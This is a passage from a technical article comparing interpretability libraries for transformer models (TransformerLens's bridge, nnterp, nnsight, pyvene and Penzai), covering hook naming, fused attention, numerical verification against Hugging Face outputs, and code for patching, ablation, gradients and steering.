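An old hook name may not refer to the same tensor once a library wraps the original model code. In HookedTransformer, hook_attn_out is the vector that attention adds to the residual stream, and hook_resid_mid is the stream after that addition. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists both names as aliases of blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out, but one tensor can't be both. For a Llama-style model, a user can check which it is by adding blocks.0.hook_in and blocks.0.attn.hook_out. If the sum equals blocks.0.ln2.hook_in, then blocks.0.attn.hook_out is attention's contribution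 alone.

Some differences come from the models themselves. OLMo 2 normalizes after attention and the MLP instead of before them, so several old names for block inputs refer to a different point in the stream. DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models compress keys and values together, so the bridge has no separate hook names for the key and value inputs.

TransformerLens will remove HookedTransformer in its next major version, but sets no hard deadline for migrating before then. According to the contributing guide on a mirror of the TransformerLens site, changes to HookedTransformer's internals are now merged "essentially untested at the acceptance level". Anyone reproducing old results would do better to stay on the exact version that produced them.

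New releases soon followed 3.0. The package-tracking site depscope listed *transformer-lens* at version 3.1.0 on 3 May 2026. By June, the documentation covered more than 50 model families and again described options for loading a model across several GPUs, which 3.0 had dropped.

### nnterp changes only the names

Dumas published nnterp in November 2025, five months before TransformerBridge came out. It builds on nnsight, which runs the Hugging Face model and gives user code access to its modules during the pass. nnterp adds a dictionary of module names for each model family. For GPT-2, transformer.h becomes layers, attn becomes self_attn and transformer.ln_f becomes ln_final. Llama needs hardly any changes because the naming scheme follows Llama's. Every model then has embed_tokens, layers, ln_final and lm_head, and every layer has self_attn and mlp.

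This example adds the output of layer 3 to the output of layer 10:

```
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2")
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    early = model.layers_output[3]
    model.layers_output[10] = model.layers_output[10] + early
    logits = model.logits.save()
```

The researcher can run the same code on Llama by changing only the model's name and, if the model is deeper or shallower, perhaps the layer numbers. `layers_output` always gives the activation tensor, whether the layer returns a bare tensor or a tuple, so the code doesn't need `output[0]`, which is wrong for a bare tensor. The original module names still work.

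If nnterp doesn't recognize a model family's module names, the user lists them in a `RenameConfig`, for example `layers_name="custom_layers"`. This takes a few lines, much less than an adapter, partly because nnterp's naming scheme goes no deeper than the attention and MLP blocks. In *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers*, Dumas lists access to queries, keys and values, and helpers for gradients, among the features still missing from version 1.3.0. Researchers can still reach Llama's `q_proj` through nnsight, but that code won't work on GPT-2.

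In the paper's abstract, Dumas says the library covers 16 architecture families, but in the body he says 21. The appendix lists 26 Hugging Face model classes that passed his tests, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GLM-4 and Bloom. Attention probabilities were available for 22 of the 26.

To get the attention probabilities, the user loads the model with `enable_attention_probs=True` and then reads or sets, for example, `model.attention_probabilities[5]`. For each new model family, someone has to find the operation in Hugging Face's attention function that produces the probabilities, usually the dropout step, and write a short class that points nnsight to it.

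Each time nnterp loads a model, it runs four quick tests to check that outputs have the expected shapes, attention probabilities sum to 1, edits affect the output, and causality still holds when a run skips layers. According to Dumas, these tests caught the change from tuples to tensors in Transformers 4.54 on the day of its release. He calls them sanity checks and warns that they can miss subtle bugs. For example, probabilities from the wrong layer would have the right shape and sum to 1. The command `python -m nnterp run_tests` runs the full suite on a user's own models.

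### What the original code doesn't expose

A wrapper can expose only quantities that the original code computes, and many fast models never compute a full table of attention probabilities. They use a fused attention kernel, a single GPU program that performs all the steps of attention together. FlashAttention is the best-known example, and PyTorch offers similar kernels under the name SDPA. For one query, such a kernel goes through the earlier tokens, in practice block by block, and keeps three running quantities. With sⱼ as the score of token j and vⱼ as its value vector, the updates are:

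m′ = max(m, sⱼ)
ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + e^(sⱼ − m′)
o′ = e^(m − m′) o + e^(sⱼ − m′) vⱼ

Here m is the largest score so far, and subtracting it keeps the exponentials from overflowing. After the last token, o/ℓ is the head's averaged value vector. Computing the attention probability of token j, e^(sⱼ − m)/ℓ, requires the final m and ℓ, but by the time the kernel has them, it has discarded sⱼ.

Not storing the attention probabilities saves a lot of memory. On a prompt of 8,192 tokens, a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × 8,192² of them, which take up about 4.3 GB at 16 bits each. A researcher who has cached the queries and keys can recompute the probabilities for a few heads, as long as the calculation applies the rotary step, which comes after q_proj's output. But the researcher can't edit the probabilities this way, because the kernel has no input for a changed pattern.

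Both libraries therefore switch to "eager" attention, a slower implementation that writes out the whole table. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* cites attention-hook support as the reason. Eager attention rounds differently, so the cached activations can differ slightly from those the same model produces at its usual settings.

Fused query-key-value matrices cause a milder problem. GPT-2's c_attn turns 768 numbers into 2,304, and the bridge splits the result into three equal parts. That split would be wrong for a model with fewer key-value heads than query heads. If Llama-3.1-8B had a fused matrix, its output would have 4,096 numbers for queries, 1,024 for keys and 1,024 for values, and splitting it into thirds would label half of the query numbers as keys.

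After splitting GPT-2's matrix, the bridge also computes the scores and the attention pattern itself so that it can put hook points on them. This means rewriting some of the model's code again, which has led to the same kind of bug as before. A rotary embedding rotates pairs of coordinates. Some models pair neighbours, such as 0 with 1, and others pair each coordinate in the first half of a head with its counterpart in the second half. The bridge's code for DeepSeek-style attention read the setting that chooses between the two but never applied it, so its attention outputs differed from Hugging Face's by about 0.005 on models that pair neighbours. The developers found the bug in 2026 when they added GLM-4.7-Flash. DeepSeek V3 also pairs neighbours by default, but its existing tests had evidently not exposed the problem.

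The bridge also can't start in the middle of the network from a stored residual stream, as HookedTransformer can, because Hugging Face's code controls the loop over layers. In a patching sweep over all layers, the model therefore has to recompute the unchanged layers below each patch, which roughly doubles the work.

Wrappers also have to keep up with changes in Hugging Face's releases. TransformerLens' developers had to adapt when Transformers 5.0 moved a rotary setting and changed the shape of the routing scores in mixture-of-experts models. If Hugging Face renames a module, the adapter's path to it usually raises an error immediately, but a change in what a module returns can go unnoticed, as the switch from tuples to tensors did. A paper that reports activations should therefore give the versions of both Transformers and the interpretability library.

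### Checking the activations against the model's own

The most direct check is to run the plain Hugging Face model on the same tokens and compare. This function does so for the residual stream entering each layer and for the logits:

```
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

def gaps(name, dtype):
    hf = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
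        name, torch_dtype=dtype, attn_implementation="eager")
    bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
        name, device="cpu", dtype=dtype)
    ids = bridge.to_tokens("The quick brown fox")
    with torch.no_grad():
        ref = hf(ids, output_hidden_states=True)
        logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(ids)
    layers = [
        (ref.hidden_states[i] - cache[f"blocks.{i}.hook_in"]).abs().max()
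        for i in range(bridge.cfg.n_layers)]
    return layers, (ref.logits - logits).abs().max()
```

Both models get the same token IDs, so the bridge's extra beginning-of-sequence token can't cause a mismatch. The function compares the layers' inputs because, in GPT-2 and Llama, the last of Hugging Face's hidden states has already been through the final normalization. Comparing it with the last layer's output would show a false mismatch.

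If the first large gap is at the input of layer 7, the fault is in layer 6. The type of gap is often a clue to the cause. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* traces a gap already present in the embeddings to a missing scale factor, as in Gemma. If the queries, keys and values match but the attention output drifts, it attributes the drift to a wrong number of key-value heads.

Small gaps are harder to judge. TransformerLens gives these limits for ordinary rounding, measured as the largest absolute difference:

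| Precision and attention | Ordinary rounding |
|---|---|
| float32, eager | below 0.00005 (suspicious from 0.0001) |
| float32, SDPA | below 0.0005 |
| bfloat16, eager | below 0.01 |

The rotary bug produced a difference of about 0.005, which is a clear failure in float32 but would be within the normal range in bfloat16. This is a good reason to run the check in float32 even if the study itself uses 16 bits.

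When a gap could be either rounding error or a bug, TransformerLens recommends repeating the run in float64. Its rounding step is 2²⁹ times finer than float32's, so a gap due to rounding should shrink by about eight orders of magnitude. A gap of 0.0003 is rounding error if it falls to around 10⁻¹² and a bug if it stays the same. Llama is a partial exception because Hugging Face's code converts to float32 inside RMSNorm and the softmax, whatever precision the user chooses. If a wrapper recomputes either step, some float32 rounding error can remain.

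Float64 needs 8 bytes per weight, or 64 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for running models on its own chips, has a test for ported models that avoids this memory requirement. It runs one component at a time and divides the port's error by the original code's error when run in bfloat16 instead of float32. A ratio near 1 means the port adds no extra error, while a ratio between 3 and 10 probably means there is a bug.

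Both runs also need the same settings and the same batch. *Numerical Stability*, from the documentation for Bergson, a library that computes gradients for individual training examples, warns that fused attention can give an example different gradients depending on what else is in its batch. Generated text is also a poor basis for comparison. Bamba, a hybrid model from IBM, once chose a different final token under the bridge than in Hugging Face's own generation function. The developers traced the difference to Hugging Face's model. On a tiny test version, the model's results varied by up to 0.019 depending on whether it reused stored results for earlier tokens, while the top two candidates were only 0.0027 apart. The bridge's output matched the wrapped model's bit for bit.

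Matching values show that the cache is correct, but edits may still have no effect. This can happen if the model's code replaces a tensor after the hook has read it. nnterp tests for this each time it loads a model. Before trusting a patch that appears to do nothing, a researcher using the bridge can set one layer's output to zero and check that the logits change.

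## How does nnsight run a researcher's code inside the forward pass?

nnsight runs the original model code, as TransformerBridge does, but its users don't have to write hook functions or adapters. They write ordinary Python in a trace, and read or assign a module's input and output as if those values already existed. Since version 0.5, nnsight has run this code in a separate thread and paused it whenever it needs an activation that the model hasn't computed yet. Earlier versions recorded the user's operations as a graph and executed them later.

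The library comes from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project at Northeastern University that can also run the same traces on its own machines.

### Wrapping a model

nnsight can wrap any PyTorch module, including a small network like this one:

```
import torch
from nnsight import NNsight

net = torch.nn.Sequential(
    torch.nn.Linear(4, 8), torch.nn.ReLU(), torch.nn.Linear(8, 2))
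small = NNsight(net)

with small.trace(torch.rand(1, 4)):
    small[0].output[:] = 0
    result = small.output.save()
```

The wrapper has the same tree of modules as the network, so `small[0]` is the first linear layer. The trace sets that layer's output to zero, so `result` contains only the last layer's bias. Every module has an `output`, an `input` (its first positional argument) and `inputs` (all its arguments).

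For language models, nnsight uses a class called TransformersModel, which loads a Hugging Face model with its tokenizer so that a trace can start from text (NDIF, *nnsight* project page, version 0.8.4, November 2026). The modules keep their Hugging Face names, such as `model.transformer.h` for GPT-2's layers.

### The intervention graph of 2024

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the first design with an edit to three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B:

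```
with lm.trace("The truth is the"):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

Here `mlp` is the matrix that maps the MLP's hidden layer back to the residual stream, and `neurons` is the list [394, 5490, 8929]. With these three values set to 10, the model gives the opposite answer, such as "lie" instead of "truth".

In that design, the variables in the block were placeholders without values, and every operation on them added a node to a graph, so no activation changed when Python reached the second line. When the block ended, nnsight ran the model and the user's operations together.

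Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the model as a graph C = (V, A, E). V contains the tensors, A contains the operations (here PyTorch modules) and E contains the connections between them. The user's code forms a second graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′), and two sets of connections join it to the first:

getters: G ⊆ V × A′
setters: S ⊆ V′ × A

A getter takes a tensor from the model to one of the user's operations, and a setter takes a result back to a module. In the example, a getter fetches the matrix's input and a setter returns it with the three values changed. Another getter fetches the output to be saved.

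The combined graph must not contain a cycle. A researcher can add layer 3's output to layer 10's, but can't use layer 10's output to change layer 3 in the same pass. Later versions have the same limit, since layer 10's output doesn't exist yet when layer 3 runs.

Users could save the graph as a JSON file, keep it under version control or send it to another machine that already had the model in memory. But the stand-ins held no numbers. A post on the PyTorch developers' forum, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, describes the tensors inside the block as defining a computation plan, with concrete tensors only outside it. A Python `if` needs a true or false value immediately, so it couldn't depend on an activation. nnsight had to provide its own replacements for conditions, loops, function calls and lists.

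### Version 0.5 runs the code itself

NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, a manual for AI coding assistants, links the change to version 0.5. NDIF's release notes date version 0.5.6 to 29 September 2025, so the new design was available by then. The change was probably made so that ordinary `if` and `for` statements would work inside a trace and most of the special replacements would become unnecessary, since the guide lists both as improvements.

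A trace now runs as follows:

1. nnsight finds the source code of the block, compiles it into a function and skips the block itself.
2. It starts the function in a worker thread. The code runs normally until it needs a value from the model, and then it waits.
3. The model begins its forward pass. When the requested module finishes, a PyTorch hook passes the real tensor to the worker.
4. The model waits while the worker reads or changes the tensor.
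5. When the worker requests another value or finishes, the model continues with the tensor as the worker left it.

Because the worker has actual tensor values, a researcher can write `if hidden.abs().max() > 100:` and edit a later layer only when the condition is true. The researcher can also print a tensor's shape or mean.

nnsight adds little time. NDIF reports a fixed overhead of about 0.3 milliseconds per trace, plus 0.03 to 0.2 milliseconds for each value requested. In its example, reading 12 layers takes about 6 milliseconds with 12 traces and 0.7 milliseconds with one.

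### Read, edit and save

This trace for version 0.8.4 ablates the MLP in GPT-2's first layer and keeps two results:

```
import nnsight
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
layers = model.transformer.h

with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    layers[0].mlp.output[:] = 0
    hidden = layers[6].output.save()
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
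```

The option `dispatch=True` loads the weights immediately. In the first line of the trace, the worker waits for the first layer's MLP to run and then overwrites its output with zeros. The `[:]` changes the existing tensor, while `layers[0].mlp.output = new` would replace it with another tensor.

The next line reads the residual stream after layer 6, which has shape [1, 10, 768]. The prompt has ten tokens, and unlike TransformerLens, nnsight doesn't add a beginning-of-sequence token. Without `save()`, the value would be lost at the end of the block. NDIF recommends `nnsight.save(x)` for lists, numbers and other non-tensors.

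The first example on NDIF's project page makes a much cruder edit, zeroing the output of the whole first layer. That output is the residual stream, which includes the token embeddings, so no information about the prompt reaches the next layer and the model makes the same prediction for any prompt.

If the code saves `layers[0].output` and then sets it to zero in place with `[:]`, the saved variable contains zeros, because both lines refer to the same tensor. Saving `layers[0].output.clone()` before the edit keeps the original values.

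To cache many modules at once, the user calls `tracer.cache()` at the start of the trace. By default it stores the output of every module, and a `modules` argument limits it to a chosen list. If the trace makes edits, the cache contains the edited values.

Inside the trace, the user can also call a module on any tensor. For a logit lens on layer 6, the call is `model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(hidden))`. nnsight runs the modules' `forward()` functions directly, so these calls don't trigger the hooks.

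### Two prompts in one batch

Activation patching needs a value from one prompt while another is running. In nnsight, each prompt gets its own `invoke` block:

```
with model.trace() as tracer:
    barrier = tracer.barrier(2)
    with tracer.invoke("The Eiffel Tower is in"):
        clean = layers[5].output[:, -1]
        barrier()
    with tracer.invoke("The Colosseum is in"):
        barrier()
        layers[5].output[:, -1] = clean
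        patched = model.output.logits[:, -1].save()
```

Both prompts go through the model in one forward pass, but each block can access only its own rows of the batch, so the user doesn't need to track row numbers, which the plain hook that patched the Louvre prompt required. The user still has to keep track of token positions. If the prompts differ in length, index -1 is the last real token of both only if the tokenizer pads on the left.

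Each block has its own worker thread, and only one thread runs at a time. The first worker pauses at layer 5, which lets the second one start. The barrier makes the second worker wait until the first has its vector. Otherwise, the second would try to read `clean` before it existed and stop with a NameError.

NDIF recommends a barrier whenever two blocks share a value and access the same module, but its guide and *nnsight*, the project page for version 0.6.2, both show an example that copies embeddings between prompts without one. The guide says elsewhere that this fails.

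An `invoke` block with no prompt sees the whole batch, so it can apply the same edit to every prompt.

### A gradient

A gradient shows how much a chosen output would change if an activation changed slightly. This trace computes it for the logit of " Paris":

```
paris = model.tokenizer.encode(" Paris")[0]

with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    hidden = layers[6].output
    score = model.output.logits[0, -1, paris]
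    with score.backward():
        grad = hidden.grad.save()
```

`grad` has the same shape as `hidden`. Adding a small vector δ to the activation at one position changes the logit by approximately g · δ, where g is the value of `grad` at that position. One backward pass gives this estimate for every position, while patching needs a separate run for each. The estimate becomes unreliable for large changes because the model isn't linear.

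The inner block only allows access to gradients, so the code has to fetch `hidden` and `score` before that block. Gradients become available from the last layer to the first, so a researcher who wants them for layers 5 and 10 must request layer 10's first.

### An edit at every generation step

When a model writes text, it runs one forward pass per new token. The loop below adds a steering vector, `direction`, at each of five steps:

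```
with model.generate("The Eiffel Tower is in", max_new_tokens=5) as tracer:
    tokens = nnsight.save([])
    for step in tracer.iter[:5]:
        layers[10].output[:, -1] += 0.5 * direction
        tokens.append(model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1))
```

The model processes the whole prompt in the first pass and usually only the newest token in each later pass, so the index -1 always selects the latest token. A condition such as `if step == 2:` would limit the edit to a single step.

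An unbounded loop, `tracer.iter[:]`, waits for another step after generation has ended, so any code below it never runs. According to the guide, nnsight only issues a warning, and the user may not notice the problem until Python raises an error because a variable from the skipped code doesn't exist. A bound, as in `tracer.iter[:5]`, presumably helps only if the model generates that many tokens. It is safer to put the code that follows the loop in a separate `invoke` block with no prompt.

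### Source tracing

With source tracing, nnsight can reach individual calls inside a module as well as the module's own inputs and outputs. When the user accesses a module's `source`, nnsight rewrites the module's forward() function so that every function or method call in it has its own input and output. The documentation of graphpatch 0.2.3, another patching library, predates this feature and describes nnsight as limited to module inputs and outputs.

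Printing `layers[0].attn.source` shows the code of GPT-2's attention block, with a name for each operation. One of them is `attention_interface_0`, the call that computes attention:

```
with model.trace("Hello"):
    pair = layers[0].attn.source.attention_interface_0.output.save()
```

In the guide's printout, this call returns the averaged values first and the attention probabilities second, so the probabilities are `pair[1]`. The guide's example for extracting attention patterns mistakenly takes item 0. A shape check catches this error, because the probabilities should have shape [batch, head, position, position].

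Changing `pair[1]` has no effect on the prediction, because the function has already used the probabilities to compute the averages. To edit the probabilities before that step, the user has to go one level deeper with a second `source`. nnterp uses this method.

Source tracing can't access the operations inside a fused attention kernel, so the researcher still has to load the model with eager attention. An update to Transformers can also change the operation names even if the module names stay the same.

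### What nnsight demands of the model

nnsight needs a PyTorch model whose interesting steps are modules or calls in a readable forward() function. It needs no adapter or rewritten model. For models outside the ready-made classes, though, the user has to write two short methods before nnsight can combine several prompts into a batch.

Users have to know the model's module names and output shapes. Printing the model shows its module names, and `model.scan("Hello")` runs the trace with fake tensors that have shapes but no values. An edit to position 10 of a five-token prompt fails in the scan, before the real model has run. Users can define aliases for module names when they load a model, or use nnterp's common names.

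Requests within a block must follow the order in which the model runs its modules. This trace breaks the rule:

```
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    late = layers[5].output.save()
    early = layers[1].output.save()
```

The worker first waits for layer 5. By the time it requests layer 1's output, the model has already passed that point and can't go back. Parts of the guide say this causes a deadlock, in which both threads wait forever, but its table of errors lists an exception:

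```
OutOfOrderError: Value was missed for model.layer.output.i0
```

The suffix `i0` means the first time the module ran, and during generation `i1` would refer to the second step. Here the user can swap the two lines. If the code can't follow the model's order, a second `invoke` block with no prompt can request layer 1 from its own thread.

This rule comes from the new design. The intervention graph only excluded cycles, and two independent reads can't form a cycle, so the lines above would have been valid in either order under its definition.

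### Changes since version 0.5

Several releases have changed the code a user writes. The entries for 0.6.2 and 0.8.4 come from comparing documentation, so some of these changes may have arrived in earlier releases.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5.8 | 10 October 2025 | `tracer.result` returns the complete output of a generation |
| 0.5.13 | 19 December 2025 | new vLLM support with tensor parallelism; optional caching of a trace's source code |
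| 0.6.2 | by April 2026 | `for step in tracer.iter[...]` instead of `with tracer.iter[...]` |
| 0.8.4 | November 2026 | `TransformersModel` instead of `LanguageModel` in the examples; GPT-2 layers return a plain tensor |

The last change can silently break old code. In 0.6.2, the output of a GPT-2 layer was a tuple, so the examples used `output[0][:] = 0` to zero the activation. The new project page says the output is a tensor, so in a batch of several prompts, the old line now zeroes only the first prompt's activation. nnsight passes on whatever the model code returns, so the cause is probably the same change in Transformers that affected plain hooks on Llama and Qwen.

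Printing the shape of an edited activation once would reveal this problem immediately.

### How hard is it to debug?

In April 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute who had built a competing plugin for vLLM wrote that they found the intervention graph approach challenging to debug. The graph could make debugging harder because an error in the user's code might appear only after the block had ended, when nnsight executed the node. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used fake tensors to check shapes and data types while building the graph, but these checks can't catch errors that depend on actual values.

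nnsight had dropped this design at least six months earlier. The researchers benchmarked version 0.6.3, which runs the user's code directly, so they may have been describing experience with an older version or using the old name for the new mechanism. Taken literally, their criticism doesn't apply to version 0.5 or later.

Debugging has become easier. `print` shows real values, and `breakpoint()` stops the code inside the trace, where the user can inspect an activation. If someone requests layer 100 of GPT-2, Python raises an ordinary IndexError. nnsight rewrites the error report to point to the line in the user's file, although that line ran as part of a compiled function in another thread. A debug setting also shows nnsight's internal steps.

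Some of the difficulty remains because the code still doesn't run where the user wrote it. nnsight has to find the source text of each trace, which can fail for functions that a program creates while running. Errors in gradient code identify tensors by long ID numbers instead of module names. Stored source code can also go out of date. In the instructions for testing nnterp 1.3.0, Dumas requires clearing the test cache "for now" because nnsight's source tracing can otherwise break, and adds that clearing it may not be enough.

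It is harder to find mistakes that don't raise an error, such as saving a tensor just before overwriting it or editing only the first prompt in a batch. Users can make both mistakes with plain PyTorch hooks too. The zeroing test from the previous section catches the second mistake if the user checks every prompt's logits.

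## What do pyvene and Penzai ask of the model instead?

TransformerLens hooks and nnsight traces are pieces of Python that run during the forward pass. pyvene and Penzai, both described in 2024 papers, represent the edit as data instead. In pyvene, the researcher fills in a configuration and the library attaches the hooks. In Penzai, the model itself is a data structure, and the researcher makes a changed copy of it. pyvene needs only a list of where the modules are in a model family, but Penzai needs the whole model rebuilt from Penzai's own components.

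### An edit written as a configuration

pyvene works on PyTorch models and comes from Stanford's natural language processing group. Wu (2024), in *Introduction to pyvene*, calls the prompt whose run changes the base, and the prompt that supplies the activations the source. This code patches GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8:

```
import pyvene as pv

config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "layer": 8,
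    "component": "block_output",
    "unit": "pos",
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention})

_, tokenizer, gpt2 = pv.create_gpt2()
patcher = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)

_, patched = patcher(
    tokenizer("The capital of Spain is", return_tensors="pt"),
    [tokenizer("The capital of Italy is", return_tensors="pt")],
    {"sources->base": 3})
```

`block_output` is pyvene's common name for the residual stream leaving a layer. The unit `pos` means the edit applies to whole token positions, and `VanillaIntervention` replaces the base activation with the source activation. Other intervention types add a vector, set the activation to zero, add noise or only collect the activation.

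The patch above affects " Spain", the fourth token. The tutorial's comments call position 3 the third token, but in another example Wu gets the same output by zeroing row 3 of an ordinary PyTorch mask, so the count must start at zero.

Calling `patcher.save("folder")` writes the configuration to disk, and an option also uploads it to Hugging Face, according to Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.intervenable base.IntervenableModel*. Other researchers can then load it onto their own copy of the model. Wu shared a set of steering vectors for Llama-2-7B-chat this way. The file was about 0.14 MB, while the model's weights are about 13.5 GB at 16 bits each. In Wu's single timed comparison, generating up to 64 tokens took 2.7 seconds with steering and 2.2 without.

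The saved configuration leaves out the position and the two prompts, which the user passes when calling the model and has to publish separately. pyvene also accepts an ordinary Python function in place of a built-in type, but saving works only with the supported types.

A pyvene configuration can list several edits. In parallel mode, pyvene applies them all to the base run. In serial mode, it can patch one source into a second source and then patch the result into the base. Configurations also work for recurrent networks, which run the same module once per time step. A plain hook doesn't track the time step, but pyvene's hooks do, so a user can copy the activation from step 6 of one run into step 3 of another.

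### Learning which part to swap

The patch above replaces all 768 numbers at one position, but only part of that vector may represent the country. Swapping a few coordinates may not isolate that part, because the model may store the country along a direction that mixes many coordinates. pyvene can learn such a direction with distributed alignment search (DAS).

Let R be a matrix with k rows of length 768, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The intervention is

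h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

R h gives the coordinates of h in a k-dimensional subspace. The formula replaces the base's coordinates in that subspace with the source's and leaves the part of the base orthogonal to it unchanged.

With two dimensions and k = 1, let the base be (3, 1), the source (1, 5) and the direction (0.6, 0.8). The base's coordinate along this direction is 2.6 and the source's is 4.6. The difference is 2, so the new vector is (3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6). Its coordinate along the direction is now 4.6, like the source's. Its coordinate along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is still −1.8, as in the base.

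To learn the direction, Wu changes two entries of the configuration:

```
"intervention_type": pv.LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention,
"low_rank_dimension": 1
```

Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run the Spain prompt with the current direction's coordinate taken from the Italy prompt.
2. Compute the loss for the answer " Rome", which is low if the model gives that answer a high probability.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to R, and adjust R.

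The direction has 768 trainable numbers, while the model's 124,439,808 weights can stay fixed. Wu shows the gradient calculation for a single pair of prompts. For a full training run, pyvene has `train_alignment`, which uses Adam with a default learning rate of 0.001.

Wu argues that a low loss over many examples would mean the researcher can causally control the model. That is plausible, but training selects R because it produces the desired answer, so the direction needs at least to work for countries that weren't in the training pairs. Even then, the swap might succeed through a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

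pyvene can also do the reverse, keeping the intervention fixed and training the model's weights. Researchers use this to make a network adopt a particular causal structure.

### Model families and maintenance

pyvene has a file for each model family it supports, which maps pyvene's common names to the family's Hugging Face modules and gives the size of each activation (Stanford NLP, *pyvene.models.backpack_gpt2.modelings_intervenable_backpack_gpt2*). Wu's tutorial uses GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Llama. pyvene's release notes add Mistral, Gemma and two families that combine text with images, LLaVA and BLIP. Safety CLI, a service that tracks software packages, lists OLMo as new in version 0.1.5 and Gemma 2 as new in 0.1.6.

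A model outside these families still works if the user gives a module's full path, such as `h[0].mlp.output`. Wu edits an image classifier this way. To use the common names, the user adds an entry to each of two dictionaries. Slightly rewritten, this is the core of Wu's example for Flan-T5, a model with separate encoder and decoder stacks:

```
family = type(t5)
hook = pv.models.constants.CONST_OUTPUT_HOOK
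path = "encoder.block[%s].layer[1]"

pv.type_to_module_mapping[family] = {"mlp_output": (path, hook)}
pv.type_to_dimension_mapping[family] = {"mlp_output": ("d_model",)}
```

The `%s` stands for the layer number. The mapping is easy to get wrong. In Hugging Face's code for T5, this module adds its input back before it returns, so the activation called `mlp_output` is really the residual stream. Wu's example sets it to zero and runs without an error, even though this erases everything the model has computed for that token. The full example also maps `attention_input` to a module's output.

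Development of pyvene has slowed. Version 0.1.6 came out on 6 November 2024, according to RepositoryStats' *stanfordnlp / pyvene*, and the latest version on the Python Package Index on 14 November 2026 was 0.1.8. The project's page on the index, Stanford NLP's *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions*, still describes pyvene as under active development. Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source projects, recorded a code change on 1 September 2025 and listed the repository as not archived. Transformers has had a major new version since then, so anyone starting a project with pyvene should pin the version of Transformers and check that an edit changes the output.

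### A model that the user can rewrite

Daniel Johnson of Google DeepMind wrote Penzai for JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. JAX is designed to compile and differentiate functions without side effects, so hooks, which depend on global state, are awkward to use. In *Penzai + Treescope*, Johnson instead represents every step of the forward pass as an object in a tree. Linear maps, the causal mask and the softmax are separate layers nested inside larger ones. Researchers can therefore reach the attention probabilities by adding a layer after the softmax, without a special hook point.

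The function `pz.select` searches the tree and returns an edited copy. This code ablates the MLP in layer 5 of Gemma 7B, counting from zero:

```
ablated = (
    pz.select(model)
    .at_instances_of(TransformerFeedForward)
    .pick_nth_selected(5)
    .insert_after(pz.nn.ConstantRescale(by=0.0)))
```

`at_instances_of` finds the MLP in every layer, and `pick_nth_selected` keeps only the sixth match. The last line inserts a layer that multiplies the MLP's output by zero, so the MLP adds nothing to the residual stream. `model` is unchanged, and `ablated` is a second model that the researcher can run next to it. Treescope, a viewer that Johnson published with Penzai, displays the tree in a notebook, where the researcher can open layer 5 and check whether the new layer is in the right place.

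To cache an activation in Penzai, the researcher inserts a layer that stores its input. Penzai also allows edits that are hard to express as hooks, such as replacing an MLP with a linear approximation.

### Axes with names

PyTorch code selects a tensor's axes by their order. In TransformerLens, the head is the second axis of the attention probabilities but the third axis of the averaged values, `z`. If a researcher zeroes `z[:, 3]` to remove head 3, the code runs but zeroes every head's output at token 3 instead.

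Penzai gives each axis a name, such as `heads`, `seq` or `embedding`. This function zeroes head 3 wherever the head axis happens to be:

```
def zero_head_3(x):
    f = lambda v: v.at[3].set(0)
    return pz.nx.nmap(f)(x.untag("heads")).tag("heads")
```

`untag` temporarily turns `heads` into an ordinary numbered axis. The function `f` receives only a vector with one number per head, and `nmap` applies `f` across all the other axes. `tag` then restores the name. The same function works on both the attention probabilities and the averaged values, and ordinary JAX functions need no special versions for named axes.

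### What Penzai requires

A Hugging Face model can't be passed directly to `pz.select`. Someone first has to rebuild that model family from Penzai's layers and convert its weights. In 2024, Johnson listed Gemma 2B and 7B, Llama 1 to 3, Mistral 7B and the Pythia models as supported. They all use one general transformer class, but their layers are arranged differently. Pythia, for example, runs attention and the MLP in parallel, while Llama runs them one after the other.

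HookedTransformer required much the same conversion work, so Penzai shares its weakness with newly released model families. Penzai's small, reusable layers probably make the conversion easier to write, but the converted model still has to match the original numerically.

Johnson wrote in 2024 that TransformerLens supported neither efficient sampling nor computation on several devices. The second point is no longer true in general, since the TransformerLens documentation of June 2026 covers loading a model across several GPUs. Penzai may still have an advantage, because JAX can also divide the computation between devices, and Johnson's tutorial on Gemma 7B runs every step across several Google TPU chips.

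The point about sampling depends on what "efficient" means. HookedTransformer's `generate` function can keep the keys and values of earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to run the whole text again for each new token. Penzai can do the same if the user replaces each attention layer with `KVCachingAttention`. If Johnson meant this saving, the criticism doesn't apply to TransformerLens. He may have meant something faster, but he doesn't define the term or report speeds in the paper.

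### The same ablation in four forms

The Penzai edit above has a close equivalent in each of the other designs. With a plain PyTorch hook on Hugging Face's version of Gemma, it is

```
handle = model.model.layers[5].mlp.register_forward_hook(
    lambda module, args, output: torch.zeros_like(output))
```

In nnsight, where `lm` is the wrapped model, the trace is

```
with lm.trace(prompt):
    lm.model.layers[5].mlp.output[:] = 0
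    logits = lm.output.logits.save()
```

In pyvene, the configuration is

```
{"layer": 5, "component": "mlp_output",
 "intervention_type": pv.ZeroIntervention}
```

All four should give the same prediction, apart from rounding. They differ in what happens before and after the run:

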